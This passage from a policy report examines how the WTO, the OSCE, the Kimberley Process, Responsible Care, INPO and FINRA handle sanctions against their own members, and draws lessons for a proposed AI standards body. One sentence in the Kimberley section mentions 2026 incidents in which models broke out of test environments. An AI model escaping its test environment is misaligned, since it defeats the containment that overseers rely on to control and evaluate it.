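The reform left one important decision, the appointment of members to the WTO's Appellate Body, under ordinary consensus. The Appellate Body hears appeals and is supposed to have seven members, who serve four-year terms. Three of them hear each case. If any country blocks an appointment, the seat stays empty.

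The United States first used this power under President Obama, when it blocked some reappointments, although the WTO later filled those seats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, the first Trump administration blocked reappointments as terms expired, and the Biden administration continued the policy. On 11 December 2019, the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to decide a case.

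A losing country can still appeal, however, and the WTO can't adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. Because nobody can hear the appeal, it never ends. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* calls this a legal way to avoid an adverse report. The losing country has regained its veto, even though the rule on adopting reports hasn't changed.

The United States has used this route itself. On 30 January 2026, a panel ruled that American tax credits rewarding the use of domestic content broke WTO rules (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). At a meeting on 24 February, the United States appealed the ruling and blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to start filling the Appellate Body's seats, according to Kanth (2026), *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

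By 24 November the count had reached 102, and 132 members supported the proposal. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States also objected that day to Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs. Brazil can overcome that objection by asking again at a later meeting, but the 132 members have no similar way to overcome an objection to the appointments.

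The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that the members had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Even if it is wrong about many of them, it has a point about the design. When rulings take effect almost automatically, a member that thinks the judges have exceeded their powers has few ways to correct them, and may target the judges instead.

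Other countries have built a partial substitute by promising to take appeals to arbitrators. The arrangement had 61 members by March 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The EU and China joined, but the United States did not. Because joining is voluntary, the arrangement will work best among countries that already intend to comply.

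The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, rejects the idea that the whole system has stopped working. Countries have brought 55 new disputes despite the paralysis, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Many disputes still end in a settlement or in a report that nobody appeals. This is encouraging, but the loser's veto was removed mainly to deal with countries that are unwilling to settle.

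### Consensus minus one against Yugoslavia

The OSCE and its predecessor, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), have tried other ways to stop an accused state from vetoing action against itself. From 1973, the CSCE required consensus for all decisions. In January 1992, with Yugoslavia at war, its ministers agreed that the other states could act without the offender's consent in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of CSCE commitments. The text, quoted in *The Consensus Rule* (Schlager, 2020), a brief for the US Helsinki Commission, limits such action to political declarations and other political steps outside the offender's territory.

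Later that year the other states used the exception to suspend Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. This was not quite the exception's only use, although the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State* says it was. In a protest that the United Nations circulated before the suspension, Yugoslavia complained of a declaration that it could neither accept nor block because of the new rule.

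The suspension stopped Yugoslavia from vetoing CSCE decisions about the war, but there is little sign that it changed the government's conduct. The other states had planned to review the suspension by 13 October 1992, but Yugoslavia returned only in November 2000, after President Slobodan Milošević had lost power. *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (Perry, 2012) describes the suspension as one of the organisation's most difficult and, in some ways, most controversial decisions.

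Schlager gives two reasons why the states have not used the rule again. An accused state can often find at least one ally, which is all it needs to block a sanction, and many governments are reluctant to drive a member away from negotiations.

In 1994 the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly proposed a looser rule, that decisions pass with the agreement of 90% of both the membership and the financial contributors. In the twenty-member example, a sanction could then pass even if the accused and one other member objected, and its chance of passing would rise from 0.38 to about 0.75. The financial test would be riskier in an AI body, because if it measured shares of the budget, any developer that paid more than a tenth would keep its veto. In a body with only a few corporate funders, that could include every funder.

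Schlager also writes that the OSCE's chair may shelve a proposal as soon as a state threatens to object, and that states usually make formal objections in private. An AI body could at least publish each proposed sanction and the names of the members that opposed it. The accused member could still block the sanction, but customers and governments would know it had.

### The Moscow Mechanism

The OSCE has had more success with findings than with sanctions. Under the Moscow Mechanism, which the CSCE states created in 1991, a group of states can send independent experts to investigate human rights in another state without its consent. Ten states are enough in the most serious cases. The accused state can't veto the experts' report either, though the experts have no power to punish anyone.

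Schlager argues that the mechanism is still consensual, because every state accepted it in advance. Agreement was easier in 1991 because no government knew for certain which states the experts would investigate. An AI body could likewise ask developers to accept an investigation procedure when they join, before anyone has tested their next model.

States rarely used the mechanism for three decades. The legal scholar Wolfgang Benedek attributes its revival partly to a lack of other quick ways to investigate alleged abuses. The OSCE's human rights office, ODIHR, counts seventeen uses in all. On 14 May 2026, 41 states invoked the mechanism over Russia's treatment of Ukrainian children. Three experts presented their findings eight weeks later, on 9 July (ODIHR, 2026).

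An investigation of Georgia was even faster. In December 2024, 38 states used a milder procedure to ask the government for information, but were not satisfied with the answer. A smaller group invoked the Moscow Mechanism on 29 January 2026. The expert's report, which ODIHR published on 12 March, confirmed that human rights in the country had deteriorated. Georgia called the report inaccurate and politically biased, according to JAMnews' *Georgia's government called the critical OSCE Moscow Mechanism report biased* (2026).

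Georgia could reject the findings but not suppress them. Published findings may also be useful outside the OSCE. IWPR's *The Moscow Mechanism* reports that Ukrainian human rights defenders hope the missions' evidence will help them hold Russian perpetrators to account. Publishing findings is a good model for a standards body that can't agree on sanctions, since a regulator or court could act on them even if the other members would not.

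Applying the mechanism to AI raises two difficulties. Investigators of human rights abuses can interview witnesses who have left the country, but evaluators can't reconstruct a closed model from outside, so developers would have to promise in advance to give them access and let them publish. States that invoke the mechanism may also have political motives, just as a developer might request an investigation to delay a rival's release. Independent experts reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the accuser still chooses the target.

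### What the veto is for

Schlager argues that consensus makes states more willing to join a body because the body can't override their most important interests. States also find it harder to disown a commitment after expressly agreeing to it. Consensus can therefore produce weaker rules that more members follow.

This argument is serious in the case of AI, because a developer that feared a hostile majority could decline to join the body. Expelling a member could also end the body's access to that member's models and logs.

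A powerful state will sometimes give up its veto over findings. The United States accepted reverse consensus at the WTO and is still a member more than 30 years later. But it kept a veto over appointments and eventually used it to disable the appeals process. Schlager warns that an OSCE state that lost its veto over one kind of decision could similarly retaliate by blocking the budget.

The argument for consensus is much stronger when members are writing a rule than when they are judging a breach. A developer that helped write a safety threshold and accepted it has already had its chance to object. Requiring its consent again after its model has crossed the threshold lets it avoid a commitment it already made. Some bodies separate the two kinds of decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board, for example, can find a country in breach by majority vote.

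A developer's advance consent would also have to cover the routine decisions that it could later use to block a finding. Evaluators could stay in office until the body appointed successors, and last year's budget could continue if members failed to agree on a new one. Developers might resist these clauses less than a direct threat of suspension, and without them the power to suspend could have little effect.

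## The Kimberley Process and the members it did not sanction

The Kimberley Process, an arrangement among governments to keep rebel groups out of the diamond trade, has made its decisions by consensus since 2003. Its members may trade rough diamonds only with one another, so a country that loses its place loses almost all of its legal market. The members have imposed this sanction on several countries, but not on Zimbabwe, whose security forces killed diamond diggers, or on Russia, which invaded another member.

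### How the scheme works

During the 1990s, rebels in Angola, Sierra Leone, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo paid for their wars partly with diamonds. Campaigners published the evidence, and governments and traders feared consumers would boycott the stones. They began talks in the South African town of Kimberley in May 2000 and launched the certification scheme on 1 January 2003. Each member government must attach a certificate to every shipment of rough (uncut) diamonds it exports and refuse imports without one. According to News India Times' *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN* (2026), the scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries (the EU counts as one participant) and covers 99.8% of the world's production.

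The certificate means only that the shipment contains no "conflict diamonds", which the scheme defines as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. A customer might not realize that diamonds can still carry a valid certificate if a government's own soldiers forced people to dig them.

Participants in the Kimberley Process decide by consensus under its 2002 founding text, which UK law reproduces as *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008). If they can't reach consensus, the chair "is to conduct consultations". *Paddles for Kimberley* (Smillie, 2010), a reform paper by a former insider, reports that an earlier draft would have let participants vote instead, but the negotiators couldn't agree on a voting procedure. The scheme's *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003) define consensus as the WTO does, so one formal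 objection stops a decision, and they make no exception for an accused participant.

A member country accused of breaking the rules also has some control over the evidence. When there are credible signs of serious non-compliance, other members can send a review mission, but only if the accused country consents to the visit and to the team's size, membership and terms of reference. Under the scheme's founding text, the team's report goes on a restricted part of the scheme's website, and everyone involved should keep compliance matters strictly confidential.

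### What the industry can and cannot do

The World Diamond Council, which two diamond trade federations set up in July 2000, represents the industry as an observer. A coalition of campaign groups is also an observer. Observers may speak at meetings and propose decisions or amendments, but they do not take part in making the decisions, so a diamond company cannot block a sanction. The governments can withdraw an observer's invitation at any time.

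The Council still does much of the scheme's work, as the KP Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2013) describes. It has chaired the group of diamond experts since 2003 and usually has a seat on review teams, and in 2012 the members agreed that it would provide administrative support to the scheme's chair. It also promotes a voluntary system of warranties among traders. This is roughly the role that makes sense for AI developers in an evaluation body.

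The governments that vote often have their own diamond interests. Russia's government owns a third of Alrosa, the world's leading producer of rough diamonds, and Zimbabwe's state mining company was a major partner in the mines at Marange, where the killings took place. Such a government has much the same conflict of interest as a developer that votes on its own model. In 2017, observers were still asking the scheme for a conflict-of-interest policy, according to Mining Weekly's *World Diamond Council intersessional meeting guides industry*.

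### Zimbabwe

The Marange deposit, in eastern Zimbabwe, became publicly known in 2006 and attracted tens of thousands of diggers. In 2008 the authorities took control of the area by force, and at least 200 diggers died. Army units then controlled much of the digging and the illegal trade. In October 2009, Human Rights Watch was still finding forced labour, child labour, beatings and killings by the military.

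The review mission took months to arrange and visited Zimbabwe from 30 June to 4 July 2009. The team documented extensive smuggling, as well as violence by soldiers and police. It recommended that the army leave the diamond fields immediately and that the members suspend Zimbabwe. According to the Coalition, the recommended suspension was for at least six months.

The members considered this at their annual plenary in Namibia that November. Israel and Canada pushed for suspension, according to Human Rights Watch's *Kimberley Process* (2009), while South Africa, Namibia, Tanzania, the DRC and Russia backed Zimbabwe and called for technical assistance. Namibia was also chairing the scheme that year. The Russian delegation said there were no conflict diamonds in Zimbabwe. This was correct under the scheme's definition, but it didn't answer the finding about smuggling, because members must control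 their exports whether or not rebels are involved.

The plenary adopted a work plan that Zimbabwe had proposed, and did not suspend the country. Under the plan, the army would withdraw in phases, with no set dates, and a monitor acceptable to both sides would examine every shipment from Marange. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped to expose the trade in conflict diamonds, objected that the plan did not mention the abuses or the army's central role in mining and smuggling.

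Smillie later proposed letting a 75% majority suspend a member. With about 50 participants, it would then take 13 votes to defeat a suspension, and Human Rights Watch named only five governments on Zimbabwe's side. Others may have kept quiet because they knew a single objection was enough to block a suspension, so it's hard to say how such a vote would have gone.

Confidentiality made the decision easier to defend. The World Diamond Council had taken part in the review mission. In December 2009 Martin Rapaport, a prominent diamond trader, accused the Council of covering up human rights violations by not telling the trade what the mission had found. Traders were buying Marange diamonds with Kimberley certificates at the time. The Council could reply that the scheme asks observers to keep such matters confidential.

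Members also had the accusations removed from documents outside the scheme. Each year, the chair drafts a resolution on conflict diamonds for the UN General Assembly. Smillie reports that in 2009 Zimbabwe and Venezuela each insisted on deleting every reference to themselves from the draft, and China had all mention of human rights cut.

The work plan did require the scheme's approval for exports of Marange diamonds, so a deadlock would block them. In June 2010 several governments wanted to let exports resume, but talks in Tel Aviv ended without agreement, and exports stayed restricted under the same rule that had protected Zimbabwe from suspension. Global Witness and its allies called this the "least bad" outcome. They also demanded the release of Farai Maguwu, a Zimbabwean activist who had been investigating the army's role at Marange and whom the authorities had arrested shortly before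 the meeting.

According to the Coalition's timeline, the November 2010 plenary endorsed exports by two companies at Marange, but the dispute continued. In 2011 the chair passed to the DRC, one of the governments that had backed Zimbabwe. In March its chairman, Mathieu Yamba, allowed exports from Marange with immediate effect. *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist* (Rukuni, 2011) reports that the United States threatened action against anyone who bought the stones. According to *The Kimberley Process at War With Itself*, a commentary in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, the head of the scheme's monitoring group contradicted Yamba.

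Yamba tried again at a meeting in Kinshasa that ended on 23 June 2011. He authorised the exports on his own, without the monitoring for human rights abuses that the scheme had required. Civil society groups walked out. Human Rights Watch (2011) reports that the United States, the EU, Israel and Canada objected that he had bypassed consensus. It also reports that the World Diamond Council, which couldn't vote against the decision, urged its members to avoid Marange diamonds until the governments agreed.

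The Coalition boycotted the November 2011 plenary to protest a proposal to lift the restrictions. The work plan ended at that meeting, and Global Witness left the scheme. In 2012 Zimbabwe produced 10% of the world's rough diamonds by volume.

Restrictions over what happened at Marange held back exports from Zimbabwe's most important diamond field for about two years. But the Kimberley Process members never suspended Zimbabwe, and its government had a say in every step they took instead.

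### Russia and the definition

Russia has been a harder case for the scheme, whose members have not even managed to examine whether Russian diamonds were paying for the war in Ukraine. Ukraine asked the scheme to look into this after Russia invaded in February 2022. The United States, Britain and others supported the request, but Russia and several allies opposed it.

Plenaries normally end with a communiqué, which needs consensus. In 2023 Russia refused to accept one that acknowledged Ukraine's request, and the plenary ended without a communiqué for the first time, according to TRT World's *Kimberley process*. Russia could therefore keep the accusation out of the official record. A Russian official accused Western countries of sabotaging cooperation on diamonds for "their own geopolitical interests".

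The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebel movements, so diamonds that pay for a government's war, such as Russia's, do not qualify. Widening the definition requires consensus, which members had already failed to reach in 2012 and 2019.

In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, a group of governments, proposed new wording for the definition of conflict diamonds. Parker (2025), in *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*, describes a text that would have added violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and other non-state groups. But The Northern Miner's *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamonds* (2025) reports that it would also have covered violence by states. Parker's version fits better with Western governments' rejection of the proposal for failing to deal with Russia.

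The plenary in Dubai that November was the third in a row to end without a new definition. This time Australia, Canada, the EU, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom blocked it. They wanted the definition to cover states' armed forces. Many African producers argued that this would politicise the scheme and undermine state sovereignty, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*.

The World Diamond Council blamed the Western side, saying a few governments had demanded something the scheme had no authority to do. The Council has a point, because blocking the proposal left in place the old definition, which doesn't cover Russia either and gives miners less protection from militias than the African text would have. The Western governments may have feared that once members agreed on a new definition, nobody would reopen it for another 20 years. The Council's position also suits its members, since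 the African text would have improved the reputation of diamonds without stopping anyone from buying Russian ones. The civil society coalition said vetoes had come from all sides.

The 2026 plenary, in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December, had the same result. The Council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, opened it by asking for "a decision on two words". According to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*, the question passes to Ghana, which takes over the chair in 2027. The civil society coalition said members still could not agree even to acknowledge concerns that diamonds were financing Russia's war. India, the chair, wanted a consensus communiqué but had to issue a chair's statement instead.

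The members did agree on some administrative matters. Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026) lists a three-year funding mechanism for the secretariat, its 2027 budget, the choice of Armenia to chair the scheme in 2028, and a rule on who leads if there is no vice-chair. The members disagree about what the scheme is for, but they keep it running, so it isn't paralysed in the way the WTO's Appellate Body is.

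Governments that wanted to act against Russian diamonds have gone outside the scheme, and the G7 has its own certification system. The Central African Republic, which has sided with Russia in this dispute, responded by proposing that the Kimberley Process consider suspending countries that keep promoting the G7's system, according to JCK. The trade magazine Jeweller reported that the proposal was very unlikely to pass because the G7 members could block it.

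### The members that lost their place

The scheme removed countries most readily at the beginning. In 2003 a committee of seven governments, two campaign groups and the World Diamond Council checked whether each country had the laws it needed. Countries that had not shown this by the end of August were "dropped from the list", including Norway, Poland, Mexico and Brazil. Each country had to prove that it qualified, so one that did nothing lost its place without anyone having to accuse it of anything. Lebanon was removed in April 2004 because its president had not signed the necessary law, and it rejoined the next year.

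The Kimberley Process removed the Republic of Congo, a neighbour of the DRC, for misconduct. In 2004 the country was exporting far more diamonds than it seemed able to produce. Canada, which then chaired the Process, persuaded the Congolese president to accept a review mission, which surveyed the mining areas from the air in May. The team concluded that neither local production nor legal imports could explain the exports. In July the chair issued a notice removing the country. (The Coalition dates the removal to October, but Smillie quotes a press release of 9 July that announced it.) Congo was readmitted in November 2007, after meeting conditions that included an independent survey of its diamond deposits.

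Canada's notice in 2004 and Yamba's authorisation in 2011 both came from the chair, which rotates among the members every year. When the rules leave a deadlock to the chair's "consultations", the result can depend on which member holds the chair.

The Central African Republic had the clearest case against it. Rebels overthrew its government in March 2013, and in May the members suspended the country under a procedure they had agreed in 2007 but never used. The chair's notice, by Nhlapo (2013), lists 19 participants that supported the decision in writing, including the United States, the EU, Angola, the DRC, Russia and Ukraine. No participant objected, according to JCK, and the World Diamond Council backed the suspension.

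| Member | The problem | Within the definition? | Who defended it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Congo, 2004 | Exports it could not account for | Not established | Nobody prominent | Removed until 2007 |
| Venezuela, from 2005 | Stopped issuing certificates while diamonds still left the country | No | Enough members to prevent consensus | Withdrew from trade voluntarily in 2008 |
| Zimbabwe, 2009 | Killings by state forces, smuggling | No | South Africa, Namibia, Tanzania, the DRC, Russia | Work plan and restrictions on one field |
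| Central African Republic, 2013 | Rebels seized power and diamond areas | Yes | Nobody | Suspended, fully readmitted in 2024 |
| Russia, from 2022 | Diamond revenue may pay for a war | No | Central African Republic, Mali and others | None |

The definition partly explains this pattern. It made the Central African case easy and gave Russia and Zimbabwe a respectable defence. But the scheme removed Congo without proving that rebels had mined any of its diamonds, because Congo could not say where they came from. Zimbabwe and Venezuela had also lost control of their diamonds, and the members could have suspended either on that ground.

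A member's size probably also affects whether the others sanction it. Russia mined 27% of the world's diamonds by volume in 2012, and expelling it would put that production outside the scheme. Yet the members also did not remove Venezuela, a minor producer. After a critical report in 2006, they took two years to send a team, which the government kept away from the mining and trading areas. Venezuela then announced that it would halt its diamond trade, and the members accepted this. Mining continued, and most of the output probably left through Guyana and Brazil.

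Whether a member had allies seems to be the best of the three explanations. Zimbabwe had powerful friends in the region, while the government of the Central African Republic had just fallen and its neighbours wanted the rebels stopped. Five cases are too few to settle the question, particularly since the scheme was new in 2004 and its members were still worried about a boycott.

### Whether it reduced the trade in conflict diamonds

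The scheme's defenders point to its results. The civil society coalition, often a critic of the scheme, estimates that conflict diamonds made up as much as 15% of world production in the 1990s and less than 1% by 2013, and credits the scheme with part of the decline. Sierra Leone's official diamond exports rose from about $1 million in 2000 to $141 million in 2007. In a report that the United Nations (2013) circulated, the scheme attributed better security in several producing countries "largely to the effectiveness of the Process".

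That last claim is too strong. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before any government had issued a Kimberley certificate. Peace alone would have cut the share of conflict diamonds sharply and brought more of Sierra Leone's stones into legal trade. The 1% figure also relies on the scheme's own definition of conflict diamonds, which excludes everything from Marange.

Certificates still made smuggled stones harder to sell, and the scheme's records helped to expose Congo. Russia used to treat its diamond production as a state secret, but by 2004 it had agreed to report the figures to the other members. It might never have agreed if those members could have outvoted it. India argued similarly at the UN in November 2026 that such schemes work best when they are "voluntary, consensus-based, and nationally led".

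Enforcement was imperfect even when all the members agreed. In 2014 they heard that diamonds from the Central African Republic were still appearing in international shipments, according to the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on ensuring that diamonds from the Central African Republic* (2014). They later allowed the country to resume some exports under supervision.

The critics' best argument is that the scheme did some harm by failing to act, because its certificates gave diamonds from Marange a clean record they would otherwise have lacked. A jeweller might have asked where an undocumented stone came from, but a Kimberley certificate seemed to make the question unnecessary. One can accept this argument and still think the scheme reduced the trade in rebel diamonds, since those were not the stones from Marange.

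### How far AI companies resemble diamond states

The comparison with the Kimberley Process is limited because its members are states. No court or regulator had authority over Zimbabwe, so when the scheme failed to act, other governments could only refuse to trade. An AI company is subject to the laws of the countries where it operates, so courts or regulators may still be able to act if a voluntary body is deadlocked. South Africa's support for Zimbabwe also probably had more to do with regional politics than with diamonds. Developers have fewer loyalties of that kind, although they may protect one another to avoid a precedent that could be used against them.

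The scheme also doesn't show how companies would vote on each other's conduct, because it never gave them a vote. It is closer to an AI body made up of governments, some of which might own shares in a developer or depend on one. Its main sanction would also be hard to copy. Governments can shut a country's diamonds out of the market because they control customs, but a group of AI companies couldn't stop customers from using an expelled member's model.

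The dispute over the definition is easier to apply to AI. In 2002 governments defined conflict diamonds in terms of the problem they knew, which was rebel financing, and changing the definition now requires the consent of the states that the change would affect. An AI body that defined an unsafe deployment as a dangerous public release would already have missed the 2026 incidents in which models broke out of test environments. If changing that definition required consensus, the developers responsible for those incidents could block the change.

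## Industry bodies that discipline their own members

Companies in three American industries pay for bodies whose job includes policing their own members, whereas the Kimberley Process never let diamond companies vote on one another's conduct. Chemical manufacturers have the Responsible Care programme, nuclear power companies have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and stockbrokers have the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which some plans for an AI body use as a model.

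| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Member companies | Member companies | Member firms |
| Who inspects? | Each company assesses itself | INPO staff and engineers from other power companies | FINRA staff |
| Who sees the result? | The trade association | The company, other members' chief executives and the insurer | The public, once a case ends in discipline |
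| What is the penalty? | Expulsion, which the association never used | Embarrassment, higher premiums, suspension | Fines, suspensions, bans, expulsion |
| What public authority stands behind it? | None that enforces the programme | A regulator that can shut the plant | A regulator that can overturn or add to the penalty |

### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, created an environmental code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Nash found that trade associations had imposed such codes only in industries that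 the public distrusted.

Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they did not specify how much pollution companies had to cut. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could in principle satisfy by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had not expelled anyone.

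In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit each year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual emissions and that estimate, and a company counted as improving if its plants' average score fell from one year to the next.

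Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison. King and Lenox also ran a comparison that controlled for lasting differences between companies, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. This second comparison relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The evidence that the programme slowed its members' improvement is therefore weak, but neither comparison shows any sign that it helped them.

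Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry. King and Lenox compared the years before and after 1990 and found that the industry's reductions had sped up, while those of Responsible Care members had continued at roughly the same pace. They suggest that the programme may have done more to speed up reductions among non-members, by turning critics' attention to them. The association could nevertheless easily have presented the industry-wide fall as a success for the programme.

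The study acknowledges that its models explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others, and that members may have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. It also measured routine pollution, whereas Responsible Care was prompted by the accident at Bhopal. The programme could have made another such accident less likely without affecting the emissions data.

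Members were also dirtier than comparable companies to begin with. A body that punishes no one risks *adverse selection*, where the worst companies join to benefit from its good name. The difference alone doesn't show that this happened, because companies already in the association were enrolled in Responsible Care automatically in 1989. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join afterwards.

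Better evidence comes from Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash's 2003 comparison of four trade associations' programmes, which Lenox (2004) draws on in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Programmes with weak enforcement tended to attract the more polluting companies, while a forestry programme that expelled members for non-compliance attracted cleaner ones. Four programmes in different industries are a small sample, but the result makes sense because companies with poor records gain most from a credential that nobody checks.

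The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the presidential commission that investigated the 2010 spill, described Responsible Care as a success. It attributed this more to executives pressuring their peers at industry meetings than to the threat of expulsion. Executives may well have done this, but King and Lenox found no such success, at least on emissions.

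The industry responded to the study by saying that the programme had changed. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative who said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. The association later made outside certification compulsory for the management system too. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, cites a federal report that credits his research with helping to improve the programme. King has a personal interest in that claim. His data stop in 1996, so they can't show whether certification reduced pollution.

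With certification, companies no longer grade themselves, but the codes still set no target for emissions. An auditor can truthfully certify that a company has a procedure for reducing waste even if its waste has increased. The audits under the White House Accord have a similar weakness, because they check whether a developer's controls work as the developer intended.

### INPO's private grades

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter government rules. The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, kept its own inspectors and its power to shut plants.

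INPO describes its current structure in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO and has done so continuously. On paper, INPO's conflict of interest is as clear as any in AI, because its 22 members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million, and its board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives from member companies.

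The inspections are nevertheless thorough. When the National Commission examined INPO in 2010, an INPO team of about 20 people prepared for two weeks before each inspection and then spent two weeks at the site. Some were INPO's own staff and others were on loan from power companies, but engineers who joined for a single inspection could not come from the company being inspected. INPO paid its staff industry salaries, so it didn't have the shortage of experts that many government inspectorates have.

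Each plant gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. INPO shares the grades with its members but keeps them from the public, because it believes that plant workers would stop speaking frankly to inspectors if outsiders could use what they said. At its yearly conference, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. Any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. At the dinner that followed, before a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

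A poor assessment from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is more than a mild punishment because it affects a plant's insurance premiums. Nuclear plants insure themselves against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns jointly. The insurer sees INPO's assessments and charges the best plants less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and it might lose its cover. The members never have to vote for a penalty. The insurer charges a badly run plant more because it expects to pay more claims, which is much easier to defend in court than a punishment by rivals.

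If a member ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the member's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it first tells the company, and makes sure the NRC hears about it if the company doesn't report it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little scepticism and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The industry's safety record improved greatly after 1979, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, since the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. Power companies also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor that keeps shutting down sells less electricity.

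### Peach Bottom before and after the shutdown

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, was the case that made INPO's reputation. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's directors in January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, then forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO's inspectors found in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining. A year later they gave it a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the company's chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", sent a team back in April 1986, and met the company's two top executives in private. The NRC was complaining too, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. By then INPO had inspected again, found some improvement, and improved the grade to 4.

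In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to help make its operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to managers and, when that had no effect, to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. Murley told members of Congress that the NRC had confirmed the allegations that month (*Briefing of Maryland Congressional Delegation Regarding the Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, 1988).

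The National Commission gives INPO more credit, reporting that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate's letter is better evidence because he had good reason to claim the credit for INPO, yet he attributed the shutdown order to the reports of sleeping operators, which he traced to the General Electric engineers.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had put Peach Bottom in its lowest category about 15 months before the shutdown, but it could neither close the plant nor make its managers change. Because INPO kept the grade confidential, people who lived nearby had no way to know about it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the power to close the plant and had written its own critical report by June 1986, but it acted only after contractors reported a scandal.

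INPO was much more forceful after the shutdown. At the company's request, it formed a panel of five industry advisers to help with the recovery. In August 1987 it told a committee of the company's directors that the basic approach to running its nuclear plants had not changed. The next inspection put Peach Bottom back at 5. When the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, Pate insisted until it agreed. One or more witnesses in those records described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others when operators played video games or had paper-ball fights.

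Pate's letter called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He objected that the company had punished the operators and some plant managers but nobody at head office, and asked it to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded the NRC's copy on 29 January and resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Later that year Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, recommended that the NRC act against both the company and the operators who had been on shift.

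The difference was probably that after March 1987 the company needed the NRC's permission to restart, and a damning letter from INPO could lead the NRC to refuse. Before then, its managers could treat a rating of 5 as a private embarrassment. King and Lenox quote a similar view from the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO and called the NRC its "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

AI developers could easily copy the private grades, but they would lack several of the conditions that made them effective. In the 1980s, most American power companies had a local monopoly, so one company had little to gain from another's trouble. A frontier developer that learned in a closed meeting that a rival's model had failed could use that information to time its own launch. Nuclear companies also need insurance, whereas AI developers have so far released models without any insurer's approval.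 In most countries, no regulator is ready to shut a model down if its grades are bad enough.

### FINRA's fines and expulsions

FINRA is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a body run or funded by an industry that makes and enforces rules for its members. It oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, whose fees pay for most of its work. A broker that deals with the public has to belong, because federal law requires it to join a registered securities association and FINRA is the only one. An expelled broker therefore has to close its securities business, unlike an expelled chemical company, which can go on making chemicals.

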